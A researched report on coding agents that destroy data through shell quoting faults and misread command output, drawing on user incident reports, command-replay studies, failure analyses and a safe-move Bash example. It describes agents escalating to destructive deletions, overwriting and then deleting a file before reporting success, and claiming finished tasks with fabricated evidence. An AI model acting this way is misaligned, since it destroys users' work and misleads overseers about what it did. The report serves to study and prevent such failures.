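- **No confirmation.** The first post says Antigravity runs commands unsupervised by default. A reply says it asks before running terminal commands unless the user has automated that. The user later wrote that the tool often asked for permission and that people come to approve such requests out of habit, which makes the original complaint less convincing.

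The first explanation is the best, but it doesn't explain how the path became a single backslash. Faulty quoting could have caused that, as it probably did in Gupta's case.

The user's account of the damage is also unreliable in places. In the first post, the user described the loss as total and irreversible, but later recovered most of the files from cloud storage. The user also wrote in that post that the deletion had made a firmware repair necessary, which is unlikely because firmware is stored on the motherboard, not on the C: drive.

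One reply recommended having the agent on Windows write Python scripts instead of shell commands. That would avoid much of the trouble with quotation marks, but Craig's agent used a Python script.

### From a locked file to a whole drive

In *Agent wiped D*, a report on Cursor's forum, a user asked the agent to delete a desktop app it had built earlier in the session. The deletion failed because the app was still running, and Windows locks a running program's files. The agent then tried `rmdir /s /q`, passing the command from PowerShell to the Command Prompt. The quotation marks were passed incorrectly, so the command targeted the whole D: drive.

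The first command failed because an open app had locked a file. The failure did no harm, and closing the app would have fixed it. The agent switched to `rmdir` instead, which can't delete a locked file either, so the second command could not have worked even with correct quoting.

*Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C* may describe the same escalation. One reply reads the user's screenshot as showing PowerShell's `Remove-Item -Recurse -Force` followed by `rmdir /s /q`. An agent would have little reason to run the second command if the first had worked.

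Several other Cursor users report a small cleanup that became a large deletion, and blame the quotation marks:

| Report | What the agent wanted to delete | What was lost |
|---|---|---|
| *128 Gigs of data deleted in a flash* | A leftover build folder | About 128 GB, including most of the desktop |
| *Agent ran rmdir /s /q on Windows and deleted user profile data* | One subfolder | Most of the user's profile |
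| *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows* | One add-on for an image program | The image program, games and other files on D: |

Each report is one person's account, and in at least the first, the explanation comes from the agent. Some of the others may also repeat what an agent told the user. But so many people are unlikely to have invented the same command and the same kind of loss, and faulty quoting would explain that loss well because it can shorten a long path to the root of a drive.

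*[Windows] Agent Shell* attributes the deletion to a path like `"D:\path\folder\"`, in which the last backslash makes the closing quotation mark part of the name. Many Windows programs do read it that way, but the Command Prompt does not, so the explanation works only if another program, such as PowerShell, handled the path on the way.

A similar problem with an oddly named folder may have occurred on Windows. In *Deleting all files from a disk using an agent*, a Cursor user programming in Go says the agent saw a strange folder in Git, tried to delete it and emptied the disk, including 1 TB of work files. The report doesn't establish where the folder came from or how its name caused the deletion to reach the root of the disk.

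There are similar reports about Codex and Claude Code. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user says Codex deleted about 700 GB from the C: drive after a request to remove unnecessary project files. In *Claude Code vide le disque C d'un utilisateur, son NAS le sauve*, Lautier reports that Claude Code emptied a user's C: drive with a malformed PowerShell command on the night of 6 October 2026. The user had let it work overnight with permission requests switched off, and he recovered 98% of his files from a nightly backup.

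### No recycle bin, and only the failures on screen

People who delete a folder with the mouse can usually restore it from the Recycle Bin or the Trash, but `rm`, `rmdir` and `Remove-Item` bypass both. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, used the terminal to delete a folder with 15 years of family photos belonging to Nick Davidov, an investor. According to Docker, he got them back only because iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days.

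Recovery software is less useful than it used to be. A deleted file's contents often remain on a hard disk until something overwrites them, but with most solid-state drives, the operating system sends the drive a list of freed blocks, and the drive may erase them soon afterwards.

The output of a recursive deletion is also misleading, because `rm -rf` and `rmdir /s /q` normally print messages only for files they can't delete. Wolak's log had thousands of lines about system folders and none about his own files. The Codex user realised what was happening only when "permission denied" errors appeared for files outside the project.

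An agent can easily mistake such errors for a sign that the cleanup was incomplete. In *[Windows] Agent Shell*, the agent received exit code 32, which on Windows means that another program is using a file, and a note that its temporary folder still existed. It treated this as a minor cleanup failure. But the error text also listed `\Program Files` and `\System Volume Information`, which are at the top of the drive and unrelated to the temporary folder.

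## When the command that ran is not the command the agent wrote

In several of the Windows deletions, an agent wrote a command for one folder, but most of a drive disappeared. Faulty quoting was the most likely cause, though the evidence came almost entirely from users' reports. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues reported that 1,199 of 47,828 recorded shell commands had changed between the model and the program that carried them out, many without an error message.

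### One search through two shells

Shells give some characters a special meaning. A space separates words, and quotation marks hold them together, so `"build tools"` is one name and `build tools` is two. A backslash removes the special meaning of the character after it. The shell strips these marks as it reads the command, and the program it starts receives the plain name. This works well when only one shell reads the command, but a command meant for a container or another machine often passes through two, and the second receives only the text left after the first has stripped the marks.

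According to *Double Quotes*, a page of GNU's Bash manual, Bash removes a backslash inside double quotation marks only if the next character is a dollar sign, a backtick, a double quotation mark, another backslash or a line break. Outside quotation marks, it removes a backslash before any character.

Suppose that an agent wants to delete an old folder, `C:\build tools`, and first searches a project for scripts that still mention it. It writes `grep -rF "C:\\build tools" .`, where `-r` includes subfolders and `-F` makes `grep` search for the exact text. The command is correct, because Bash turns the two backslashes into one. But now a wrapper puts the whole command in double quotation marks to pass it to a second shell, and ignores the quotation marks already inside:

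| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| The agent's command | `grep -rF "C:\\build tools" .` |
| With the wrapper | `bash -c "grep -rF "C:\\build tools" ."` |
| After the first shell | `grep -rF C:\build` |
| After the second shell | `grep -rF C:build` |

The first shell takes the agent's opening quotation mark as the end of the wrapper's quotation. This leaves the path unquoted, so the command passed to the second shell ends at the space after `build`. Each shell also removes a backslash. `grep` searches for `C:build` and finds nothing. The agent concludes that no script uses the folder and that deleting it is safe.

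A correct wrapper adds a backslash before every double quotation mark and backslash in the original:

`bash -c "grep -rF \"C:\\\\build tools\" ."`

The first shell then removes only what the wrapper added.

*QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage the careless kind of wrapper does. Eight model configurations each wrote one Bash command for each of 56 small tasks, such as saving a text with awkward punctuation to a file. Each command ran directly and then again inside `bash -c "..."`. The success rate of GPT-5.6-sol fell from 94.6% to 30.4%, and all eight configurations lost between 55 and 73 percentage points. The commands were identical in both runs, so the wrapper caused the loss. Between 23% and 47% of the failed runs still returned exit code zero. Most of the tasks contain difficult characters on purpose, so these figures show how much damage such a wrapper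 does but not how often agents encounter one.

### Replaying commands without running them

Yang and colleagues looked for changed commands in recordings of real work, mainly from six developers at one company who used Claude Code and Codex on Windows in 261 sessions over 11 weeks. The commands ran in Git Bash, a version of Bash for Windows, or in the older PowerShell 5.1. The team also checked Linux recordings from nine developers and tested eight other harnesses and 22 MCP servers, programs that offer tools to a model through a common protocol.

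Some of the old commands delete or overwrite files, so running them again would have been dangerous. The team instead started each shell the way the harness does, but substituted a small program that outputs the text it receives and executes nothing. For Bash, they used `BASH_ENV`, a setting that names a file Bash runs before the command.

The team then compared the text the agent wrote with the text the shell received. Different text can still produce the same action, so they used the shell's parser, which breaks a command into its pieces, to determine whether the action had changed. For example, Bash reads `C:\\build tools` and `C:\build tools` as the same name in double quotes but as different names in single quotes.

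They used the same method to assign blame when a command had failed with a parse error, which means that Bash or Python could not make sense of the text:

- If the agent's original text doesn't parse either, the model made the mistake.
- If the original parses but a different text arrives, the path between model and program is at fault.
- If the original parses and arrives intact, the error lies in a further program that the command starts, such as Python code inside a Bash command.

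In this section, the intended command is the text the agent wrote, whatever the user wanted. If a command reaches the shell unchanged but is wrong for that shell, the model made the error.

### Which harnesses changed commands

Only 11,982 of the recorded commands contained anything that the path might alter, such as a pair of backslashes or more than a thousand characters. The 1,199 that changed are 10% of these and 2.5% of all the commands. Some of the results for individual harnesses were:

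| Harness | Changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Git Bash | 902 of 7,491 commands at risk | Pairs of backslashes became single ones, or the end of the command was missing |
| Claude Code and Codex with PowerShell 5.1 | 297 of 4,491 commands at risk | Programs received arguments without their quotation marks, or the wrong number of arguments |
| Qwen Code with the Command Prompt | 30 of 31 commands with several lines | The command ended at the first line break |
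| Gemini CLI on Windows | 2 of 20 test inputs | Arguments changed between the shell and the program |
| Terminus-2 on Linux | 186 of 245 inputs with a tab or certain exclamation marks | Bash completed or replaced text as if a person were typing |
| Claude Code and Codex on Linux | None | |

The team tested the harnesses on different inputs, so the rows are not a ranking. All ten harnesses changed something on at least one system.

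Git Bash depends on MSYS2, a layer that lets Unix programs run on Windows. Windows gives a new program its arguments as one line of text, which the program must split itself. Schindelin (2019) explains in *mingw*, a note on a change to Git, that MSYS2 removes quotation marks by different rules from other Windows programs, so Git needs two sets of quoting code. A harness that quotes its commands for ordinary Windows programs can therefore lose backslashes in Git Bash. MSYS2 also cuts off a quoted argument after about 8,000 characters, including the text that the harness adds around the command.

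Claude Code has been able to run on Windows without Git Bash since spring 2026, according to Anthropic's *Week 18 · April 27* (2026). When Git Bash is absent, it uses PowerShell, which avoids the MSYS2 problems but has its own quoting problems.

The 10% rate may be unusually high. In Windows sessions also contributed by two developers from outside the company, only 7 of 657 at-risk commands changed, or about 1%. However, the replay used the shortest wrapper that each harness produces, so it missed some commands that had been cut off inside a longer one.

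Ten of the 22 MCP servers also changed a test input but returned a success result. On Windows, a file server given the name `a:b` stored the text in a part of the file `a` that an ordinary listing doesn't show. An agent that then looked for its new file would not find it.

### Errors that blame the agent's text

The recordings contain 426 commands that failed with a Bash or Python parse error. In 306 of them, the agent wrote valid text, but the text changed on the way to the parser. The agent made the mistake in 84, and the remaining 36 failed in another program.

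Most of the 306 commands had been cut off before the end. If the cut falls inside a quoted string, Bash reports a missing quotation mark, although the agent wrote one. The agent has no sign that anything else is wrong, so it rewrites a correct command. In 162 cases, a retry eventually worked, after taking two to eight steps and using 3.9 times as many tokens as a clean request. The agent gave up after retrying in 30 cases and did not retry in the other 114.

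The team reproduced this with a test file named `test_app (v2) & more.py`. Thirteen of 15 models put the name in quotation marks, as PowerShell requires. The harness started PowerShell in a way that removed the quotation marks, so PowerShell rejected the ampersand. All 45 runs failed at the first command.

In *Commands failing due to truncated start*, a Cursor user described similar behaviour in March 2025. The user wrote that 10–50% of the agent's commands lost their first few characters, and that the agent did not identify the cause and often got sidetracked trying other approaches. Usually this only wastes time, but the new approach may be more destructive than the original command. In one of the Cursor deletions, the agent responded to a locked file by switching to `rmdir /s /q`, which emptied the drive.

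Qwen2.5-72B, which is well behind current models, made the transcript-based judgments that attributed 95.1% of the failures to the model. In a sample of 102 failures that two people had labelled, Qwen recognised none of the 56 that the path had caused. The replay method identified 54 of them and wrongly attributed one other failure to the path. A better model might flag the path as a possible cause more often, but it would still lack the same evidence.

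### Wrong commands that looked successful

Before the team installed its repair, 663 commands ran after Git Bash had merged their backslashes. Of these, 535 (80.7%) did the wrong thing without returning an error. These cases make up about 1% of all recorded commands. The study doesn't report how many of them mattered to the developer's work.

The search for `C:\build tools` could fail this way without a second shell. Suppose the agent writes `grep -r 'C:\\build tools' .` and Git Bash receives it with a single backslash. Without `-F`, `grep` reads `\b` as a word boundary instead of a backslash and the letter b, so it finds nothing and prints no error. The agent now wrongly believes that the path isn't in the files, and repeating the search would only seem to confirm it.

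In another test, 13 models had to commit a change in Git with a message that contained quotation marks. All of them wrote a correct command, but only 1 of 39 runs stored the intended message. In 19 runs, the agent wrongly reported that it had finished the task. Git had accepted a different message, so the agents had little reason to check.

A command can also fail to run at all. In *[Windows] Agent Shell tool silently no-ops*, a Cursor user reports that every command did nothing and returned zero when the project folder's path contained a `#`. The output was empty too, so an agent could treat a `cp` as a successful backup and then overwrite the original with its file-editing tool, if that tool still worked.

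### Sending the command in a form that survives

Yang and colleagues also built a repair called INTACT. Adding more backslashes and quotation marks often moves the problem to the next program that reads them. Where it can, INTACT instead sends the command by a route that the faulty layer doesn't interpret. For Git Bash, it saves the command in a file and has the shell read that file. For PowerShell, it can encode the whole script as plain letters, digits and a few symbols, and it also corrects the quoting of arguments for other programs. If INTACT has no safe form for a command, as with every multi-line command in the Command Prompt, it refuses to run the command and tells the agent.

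The main test used pairs of tasks that differed only in one piece of text, awkward in one version and harmless in the other. In 173 pairs, only the awkward version failed and at least one command had changed before it ran. When the team replayed the agent's recorded actions with the path repaired, 137 of the 173 failed tasks passed. This is the 79.2% recovery rate in the study's abstract, which could be mistaken for a result from the commercial product that uses INTACT. As a control, the team repaired the path for 187 failures in which no command had changed, and none passed.

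How much INTACT helps depends heavily on the shell setup. When three models worked through the tasks, INTACT raised the number passed from 26 to 127 of 201 with the worst PowerShell setup, but only from 109 to 125 with Claude Code's Git Bash setup. In the developers' own sessions, INTACT rerouted all 227 commands that would otherwise have changed, adding about 4 milliseconds to each.

The INTACT study concludes that an agent cannot itself repair the path its commands take. Showing the models both the text they had sent and the text that arrived made no significant difference. This conclusion is probably too pessimistic about newer models. When Li and colleagues added one sentence describing the wrapper to the prompt, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 91.1% of the tasks, almost as many as without a wrapper. The same sentence did not help two weaker models, and the three models in INTACT's repair tests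 were also fairly weak.

Relying on the model to adapt to the wrapper is still worse than fixing the wrapper. Models that adapted wrote commands that often failed without it, so the description of how commands are run has to match the real execution path exactly. When Li and colleagues instead had the wrapper escape commands correctly, all 448 produced the same outcome as when run directly.

### Did a changed command destroy data?

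Yang and colleagues report no data loss from a changed command, but they checked only whether the action had changed and did not track its effect on the developer's files. Their results therefore don't show whether any of the 535 silent cases involved a lost file.

Two reports on Cursor's forum do connect quoting with a large loss. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a user had asked the agent in June 2026 to move a project folder to another drive. The move succeeded, and the agent then tried to delete the empty folder it had left behind. About 200 GB disappeared from the C: drive, and the user had to reinstall Windows. The user later recovered the exact command from Cursor's records. With a shorter path, it was:

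`cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"C:\work\old\""`

A command of the same form emptied a D: drive in July, according to *[Windows] Agent Shell*. In both threads, people who appear to be Cursor staff confirmed that the company knew this kind of quoting could make a command delete the wrong folder.

The trailing backslash that the user in the July case blamed is not in the recorded path. PowerShell's quoting rules offer a better explanation. The June command continued with a semicolon, which separates commands in PowerShell but not in the Command Prompt, so PowerShell probably read the line first. Bash would have treated `\"` as a quotation mark inside the text. In PowerShell, a backslash has no such effect, and the quotation ends there. The Command Prompt would then have received:

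`rmdir /s /q \ C:\work\old\`

`rmdir` accepts more than one folder, and the first one here is a lone backslash, which means the root of the current drive. The agent in the Antigravity incident named the same target in its account of the deletion. This also explains why the July command emptied D:, the drive the shell was working on.

If this explanation is right, INTACT would not have saved either drive. The agent wrote a command that was wrong for PowerShell, so the study would count it as the model's error, and INTACT would have delivered it unchanged. In June, `rmdir` without `/s` would have been enough, because the folder was empty. It would also have left the root of the drive alone, since without `/s` it deletes only empty folders.

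## How often misread results ruin a task: studies of agent runs

People write incident reports after they have lost data, so those reports give little idea of how many sessions end well. Several research groups have instead collected large numbers of agent runs, most of them without any disaster, and labelled what went wrong. Zhao and colleagues attribute 30.7% of the errors that decided a failed run to a false premise. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* attributes only 2.87% of the breakdowns in real sessions to malformed commands and similar slips. These figures can't be compared directly because they count different things, and neither is a rate of data loss.

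### Finding the error that decided a run

Terminal-Bench gives an agent a task in a disposable container and scores only the container's final state. Zhao and colleagues combined seven models with three harnesses and kept the 89 tasks with nearly complete results. Of the 1,794 usable runs, 610 passed and 1,184 failed.

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run. Two people then read the whole run independently, checked the evidence and settled every label. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.78 to 0.94 on the main labels (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance). However, both had seen the same draft, which may have raised their agreement.

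For each failed run, they marked three steps, where a step is one turn of the agent with one action:

- **The decisive error** is the one that led to the failure. The annotators chose it in hindsight, and it need not be the first error in the run.
- **Lock-in** is the point after which the agent never got back on course.
- **The first visible sign** is the first output that shows something is wrong.

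In the run where an agent built a website outside its repository, the decisive error came at step 2, when `cd` silently failed. The error became locked in at step 6, when the agent tried to create a Git branch and again saw no output. The missing output is odd because Git normally prints an error outside a repository, and the published excerpt doesn't explain it. The first visible sign of the problem was an error from `git add` at step 23.

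Lock-in describes the agent's behaviour and doesn't mean the damage was permanent. At step 22 the website was complete but in the wrong folder, and moving it into the repository would probably have saved the run. Zhao and colleagues say they call an error unrecoverable only because they saw no recovery.

Failed runs lasted a median of 27 steps. The median position was step 7 for the decisive error, about step 12 for lock-in and about step 16 for the first visible sign. The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was only one step, and 39% of the failed runs had no gap. The median gap is shorter than the two medians suggest because some runs stayed recoverable for much longer, 239 of them for more than ten steps.

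Most agents carried on after lock-in:

| What the agent mainly did after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped soon afterwards | 18% | 2 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could no longer change the outcome | 28% | 9 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 8 |

(Fabricated evidence appeared in 26% of the failed runs, but it was the main activity in only 15%.)

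The second row matters most for destructive fixes. Agents that repaired the wrong problem ran the longest after lock-in and took 39% of all steps after that point. At each of those steps, the agent could overwrite or delete something to fix a fault that isn't there. The study doesn't report how many of the repairs were destructive.

Errors were also common in runs that passed, and in 71% of those runs the agent recovered from at least one, usually within about five steps. Signs of trouble appeared about equally often in passing and failing runs (74% and 72%). When they did appear, the agent acted on at least one of them in 92% of the passing runs and 37% of the failing ones. Part of that difference may come from the tasks, since errors on easy tasks are easier to understand and fix.

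### What counts as a false premise

Zhao and colleagues sorted the decisive errors into nine causes. The most common was a false premise (30.7%), followed by missing knowledge (24.0%) and neglecting a stated requirement (14.9%). Misreading a command's output, a separate category, accounted for only 4.4%, and ignoring contrary evidence accounted for 4.1%.

The share of failures that began with a misread result probably lies between 4.4% and 30.7%, and the published categories don't allow a closer estimate. The 4.4% seems to leave out some misread results, because the study's model example of a false premise is a run in which the agent misread an error message: it saw `sudo: not found` and concluded that it lacked permission. The 30.7% includes assumptions about the task that have nothing to do with any command's output.

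False premises were the decisive error in about 20% of all 1,794 runs, including those that passed, and output misreading was in about 3%. The tasks were hard, with pass rates from 19% to 45% depending on the combination of model and harness. Newer models probably fail fewer of these tasks, but false premises could still cause a similar share of the failures that remain. In every combination, the largest group of errors was the broader one in which the agent ignored, forgot or misinterpreted available information, at 44% to 80%.

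The researchers also tested whether another model could spot a lost run in time. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the beginnings of 600 runs, cut off at various points, and asked whether each had already passed lock-in. When it answered yes, it was right 82% of the time. But it recognised only 18.2% of the lost runs when given just the task name, and 28.8% when also given the requirements. It hardly ever flagged a run before lock-in. For false premises, adding the requirements raised the detection rate from 15% to 32%. Such misses would be expected if the model had only the same misleading output as the agent.

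### What developers complained about in 20,574 sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* examines 20,574 sessions of ordinary work instead of test tasks. Of these, 14,789 come from chat histories that developers saved with a tool called SpecStory and published on GitHub. The other 5,785 come from developers who had agreed to public logging of their command-line sessions. The full set runs from September 2024 to April 2026 and includes work with Cursor, Claude Code and Codex, plus a few dozen sessions with Gemini CLI.

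The study counts a breakdown between developer and agent as a misalignment only if the developer objected or corrected the agent in the conversation. GPT-5.4 extracted 29,896 possible misalignments. A second pass by the same model removed those without enough evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

GPT-5.4 also labelled each episode by kind of breakdown, and an episode could have more than one label. The most common kind, at 38.33%, was violating something the developer had explicitly asked for. Operational execution errors were the rarest of the seven main kinds, at 2.87%, or about 460 episodes. They include wrong paths, malformed commands and commands meant for another operating system.

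In one example, a developer asked an agent to deploy code to production. The agent joined two commands with `&&`, which the developer's version of PowerShell doesn't accept. The developer pasted the error message into the chat, and the agent ran the commands separately. The error was essentially harmless because the shell rejected the line before running any of it.

According to the study, agents corrected 20.21% of operational errors themselves. This must be a share of the operational errors whose resolution is visible in the conversation, because 20.21% of all 460 operational errors would be about 93 episodes, and the whole dataset contains only about 45 self-corrections. The resolution is visible in only 9.33% of all episodes, and in 91.49% of those the agent made the correction after the developer objected.

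### Why 30.7% and 2.87% can both be right

The first figure is a share of failed test runs, and the second is a share of developers' complaints. Developers seldom complain about a mistyped path that the agent corrects in the next command, so the second dataset leaves out most such mistakes, even though the agent may make dozens in a day.

The categories also describe different stages of a failure. An operational error is a fault in the command, but an agent can write correct commands while holding a false premise. If the shop owner from the first example had found out that the migration never ran and complained that the agent had called it finished, the episode would probably have been classed as inaccurate self-reporting (22.58%). If the owner had objected to the claim that the database was damaged, it would have been classed as a wrong diagnosis of the project (11.56%). Acting before gathering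 enough information caused 41% of those wrong diagnoses, and it is close to what Zhao and colleagues call a false premise.

The small share of operational errors shows that developers seldom complain about the malformed command itself. They are more likely to complain about what the agent did or claimed afterwards, so misread results may still be common in real work.

The session study is also the only one here that rates the damage to real projects. In 90.50% of the episodes, the developer lost only time or trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. Examples include publishing a release without confirmation and rewriting a project's Git history while deleting uncommitted work. Five of the 11 affected something outside the project, such as the cloud user pool that an agent's Terraform changes destroyed.

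The count of eleven is uncertain because severity was the label on which GPT-5.4 did worst, matching the experts in only 64% of a sample of 100. The researchers repeated the analysis of 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8 and reported that hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2% of episodes. This only weakly confirms the original figure, since 2% would be almost thirty times as high.

The worst sessions may also be missing. SpecStory saves its histories in a folder inside the project, so an agent that empties a drive can also delete the history of that session. The researchers could find only the histories that developers had uploaded to GitHub.

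### Damage that a passing score can hide

A test that scores only whether the agent completed its task would miss a file deleted along the way. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for finding such side effects, with 7,427 small tasks from 115 Python projects. The agent may have to complete a function, move or delete a file, or run or test existing code. Each run starts from a fresh copy of the project, and afterwards the researchers compare the copy with the original.

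They measure 11 kinds of misbehaviour, which vary a lot in severity. A program can detect some of them, such as deleting a file nobody asked the agent to delete, by comparing the files, and a model judges the others by reading the log. One of the most common violations was rewriting a function's description when the agent only had to fill in its code. GPT-5 did this in 59% of the code-writing runs with the OpenHands harness.

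The results on deletion are more worrying. When the task gave the exact path of the file to delete, the agent deleted nothing else in 300 runs across two harnesses and three models. In another set of tasks, the agent had to find and delete a file from a different project, which the researchers had placed in a folder where its imports (references to other code) no longer worked. In 175 of 300 runs, the agent deleted at least one file that belonged in the folder. GPT-5 did this in 46 of 50 runs with the smolagents harness.

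Do and colleagues say the agents made these deletions because they skipped the analysis of imports. But in the GPT-5 runs with smolagents, the agent failed to read the right set of files in only 2% of cases. It had usually opened the files and still drawn the wrong conclusion about which were broken. Reading a file does not show whether its imports work, and the agent apparently deleted files based on a guess.

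Another run comes close to a destructive fix. The agent only had to execute a function from a text-summarising program. It wrote dummy content to `_document.py`, apparently as a temporary file, but the project already had a source file of that name, and the agent overwrote its contents. After trying to run the function, it changed the dummy file and tried again. It then deleted `_document.py` as cleanup and reported success. The cleanup removed the file that would have shown the developer that something had changed.

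### The same model in a different harness

The benchmark also counts unnecessary changes to the environment, such as installing packages or running `git checkout` without being asked. Git normally blocks a `git checkout` to another branch if it would overwrite uncommitted edits. But `git checkout` with a file's path replaces that file with the version stored in Git, discarding uncommitted edits without a confirmation prompt. The study reports only a combined figure for all changes to the environment, not how often agents used either form of the command.

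When the task was to run or test a function, these were the shares of runs with such a change:

| Model | smolagents | OpenHands | Agno |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11% | 53% | 5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 3.5% | 3.5% | 2.5% |

Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 28%, but the researchers did not test it with other models.

Do and colleagues conclude that an agent's behaviour depends on its tools as well as its model. The table supports this for GPT-5 and Gemini, and a plausible reason is that smolagents had no terminal tool in this experiment. Agents using Agno failed to do what the task required in 83.5% to 98% of these runs, and an agent that doesn't run the code has little reason to change the environment, so Agno's low rates are less impressive than they look.

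The 53% figure also needs caution because Gemini 3 Flash judged these cases from the logs. In a sample of 200 runs, it agreed with human annotators 92.5% of the time, but its kappa was about zero. Do and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the rarity of violations in the sample. They may be right, but when violations are rare, a judge that never reported one would still agree with people almost every time, so the sample hardly tested whether the model could recognise a violation. The deletion figures don't have this problem because they come from comparing files.

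The researchers then tried to reduce the misbehaviour, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding prompt rules, such as inspecting relevant files first and deleting only what the task requires, made little difference. The average rate across all 11 measures rose from 12.77% to 13.02% with smolagents and fell from 18.19% to 17.04% with OpenHands.

Specialised tools worked better. One can replace the code inside a single function but can't change the rest of the file. The final system, CODE-KIT, uses a second model to choose the tools and rules for each task. It reduced the average to 6.11% with smolagents and 12.31% with OpenHands.

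Much of this gain came from better reading and more precise edits. Unrequested deletions fell only from 3.33% to 2.50% with smolagents and from 7.00% to 4.39% with OpenHands. Changes to the environment fell from 26.17% to 16.39% with OpenHands but rose slightly with smolagents. CODE-KIT adds safer tools without removing the general ones, so an agent in OpenHands can still use the shell or the ordinary file editor to do what the new tools prevent.

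### Whether one mistake makes the next more likely

A misread result can cause further errors because later steps depend on it, as in the shop example. Errors in the conversation may also make a model more likely to produce new ones, even in steps that don't depend on the old mistake.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning. The model has a list of words, each with a number. In every turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers count a turn as correct if the model updates its own previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

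If a model gets each step right with a constant probability *p* and never corrects itself, it completes *t* steps without an error with probability *p*^*t*. This probability falls to one half after about ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps, which is 69 steps when *p* is 99% and 693 when *p* is 99.9%. In the experiments, however, *p* was not constant, because the accuracy of individual turns declined as the conversation went on.

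To test whether length alone caused this, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose, even though the conversations were equally long. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect after a history without errors, but they too got worse after one with errors.

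The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, a mode in which they write out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers read the reasoning and found that these models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. A coding agent can't avoid the effect in quite this way, because it needs to know what its earlier commands did.

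Later research suggests that thinking may not always solve the problem. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the prompt lowered performance by 10–20%. The new errors tended to have the same structure as those in the failed attempts. Telling the model that an attempt was wrong did not remove the effect. However, these were reasoning problems, whereas a coding agent can often get new evidence by running another command.

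*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes a narrower version of this problem: small models tend to repeat a tool call that has just failed. The paper proposes preventing the model from generating that exact call again. Telling the model not to repeat the call works poorly, because mentioning something in a prompt can make a model more likely to produce it. Deleting the failed call from the conversation also deletes the information about why it failed.

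This would save time, but it might not make an agent safer. The Cursor agent that encountered a locked file did its damage by trying something else.

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) report more optimistic results on recovery from errors. They found 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs in which agents used websites and desktop programs. Two models drafted the labels, and three researchers checked each one. The agents recovered from 725 of the errors (52%) without outside help. The recovery rate was 55% on the desktop tasks and 33% on the web tasks, which used a different model and harness.

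Duan and colleagues also report that recovering from one error can help an agent recover from a later one of the same type. They compared pairs of errors within the same run, so the result may partly reflect that some runs are easier than others. The finding is compatible with that of Sinha and colleagues, because in the running-total experiment the wrong answers stayed in the conversation as if they were right, while after a recovery the conversation contains both the error and its correction. An unnoticed misread result is more like the wrong answers in the running-total experiment.

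### The missing rate of permanent loss

None of these studies measures how often a misread result leads to irreversible loss. To do that, researchers would have to find misread results in ordinary work, including those no developer noticed, and then check whether each one led the agent to overwrite or delete something that had no other copy.

Zhao and colleagues come closest to the first part, but their agents worked in disposable containers that held nothing of value. In their study, Do and colleagues compared files before and after each run, then restored the project for the next one. Yang and colleagues did not track file damage. Surveys of known incidents, by contrast, start from the losses and so leave out every misread result that did no harm.

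The only figure from real projects comes from the session study, which found 11 episodes of hard-to-reverse damage in 20,574 sessions, or about one in 1,900. That count covers every cause, including some that need not involve a misread result, such as publishing a release without permission. It also leaves out losses that developers did not mention in the chat. The rate for misread results alone could be much lower, or it could be higher if many of the worst sessions are missing from the data.

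The damage from a misread result depends on whether backups exist as well as on what the agent does, so even a perfect record of the agents' behaviour would not be enough to determine how often misread results ruin a task. The same commands would have caused permanent losses for Grigorev and Crane if their hosting companies had not kept copies.

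## Checks before and after a destructive command

Gupta thought Gemini CLI should have checked that his new folder existed before moving files into it. In Bash, that read-after-write check takes one line. The script below creates a folder, moves files into it and stops as soon as a step fails:

```bash
set -euo pipefail
src=/home/anna/experiments
dest=/home/anna/archive

mkdir -- "$dest"
test -d "$dest"
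realpath -- "$dest"

before=$(find "$src" -type f | wc -l)
mv --no-clobber -t "$dest" -- "$src"/*
after=$(find "$dest" -type f | wc -l)

echo "$before files before, $after after"
test "$before" -eq "$after"
```

The `-e` in the first line makes Bash stop when a command returns a non-zero status, as `mkdir` does if anything named `archive` already exists. `test -d` succeeds only if the path leads to a folder, and `realpath` prints that folder's full location. The script then counts the files in the old folder and its subfolders, moves them, and counts the files in the new folder. The options `-t` and `--no-clobber` protect the files if another program changes the new folder in the meantime.

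Suppose `experiments` holds five ordinary files and a hidden file called `.env`. The asterisk doesn't match names that start with a dot, so `mv` moves five files and returns zero. The script prints "6 files before, 5 after" and exits with an error. No file is lost, and the agent detects that one is still in the old folder.

Only the check before the move can prevent a loss. If five files had replaced each other under a single name, the count afterwards would have revealed the problem after four of them were gone. Equal counts also don't prove that the contents are intact. Comparing checksums, short values computed from each file's contents, would show that, but computing them requires reading every byte.

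If the harness keeps one Bash process for the whole session, as Anthropic's sample code does, `set -e` can end that session at the first error. The agent should therefore save the script to a file and run the file.

### Which path the check has to read

The script stores the destination in a variable so that every line uses the same path. An agent that retypes a relative path in a later tool call may check a different folder. For example, it might run `mkdir backup` in `/project/build`, while the next call starts in `/project`, which already has a folder named `backup`. `test -d backup` then succeeds even if `mkdir` failed.

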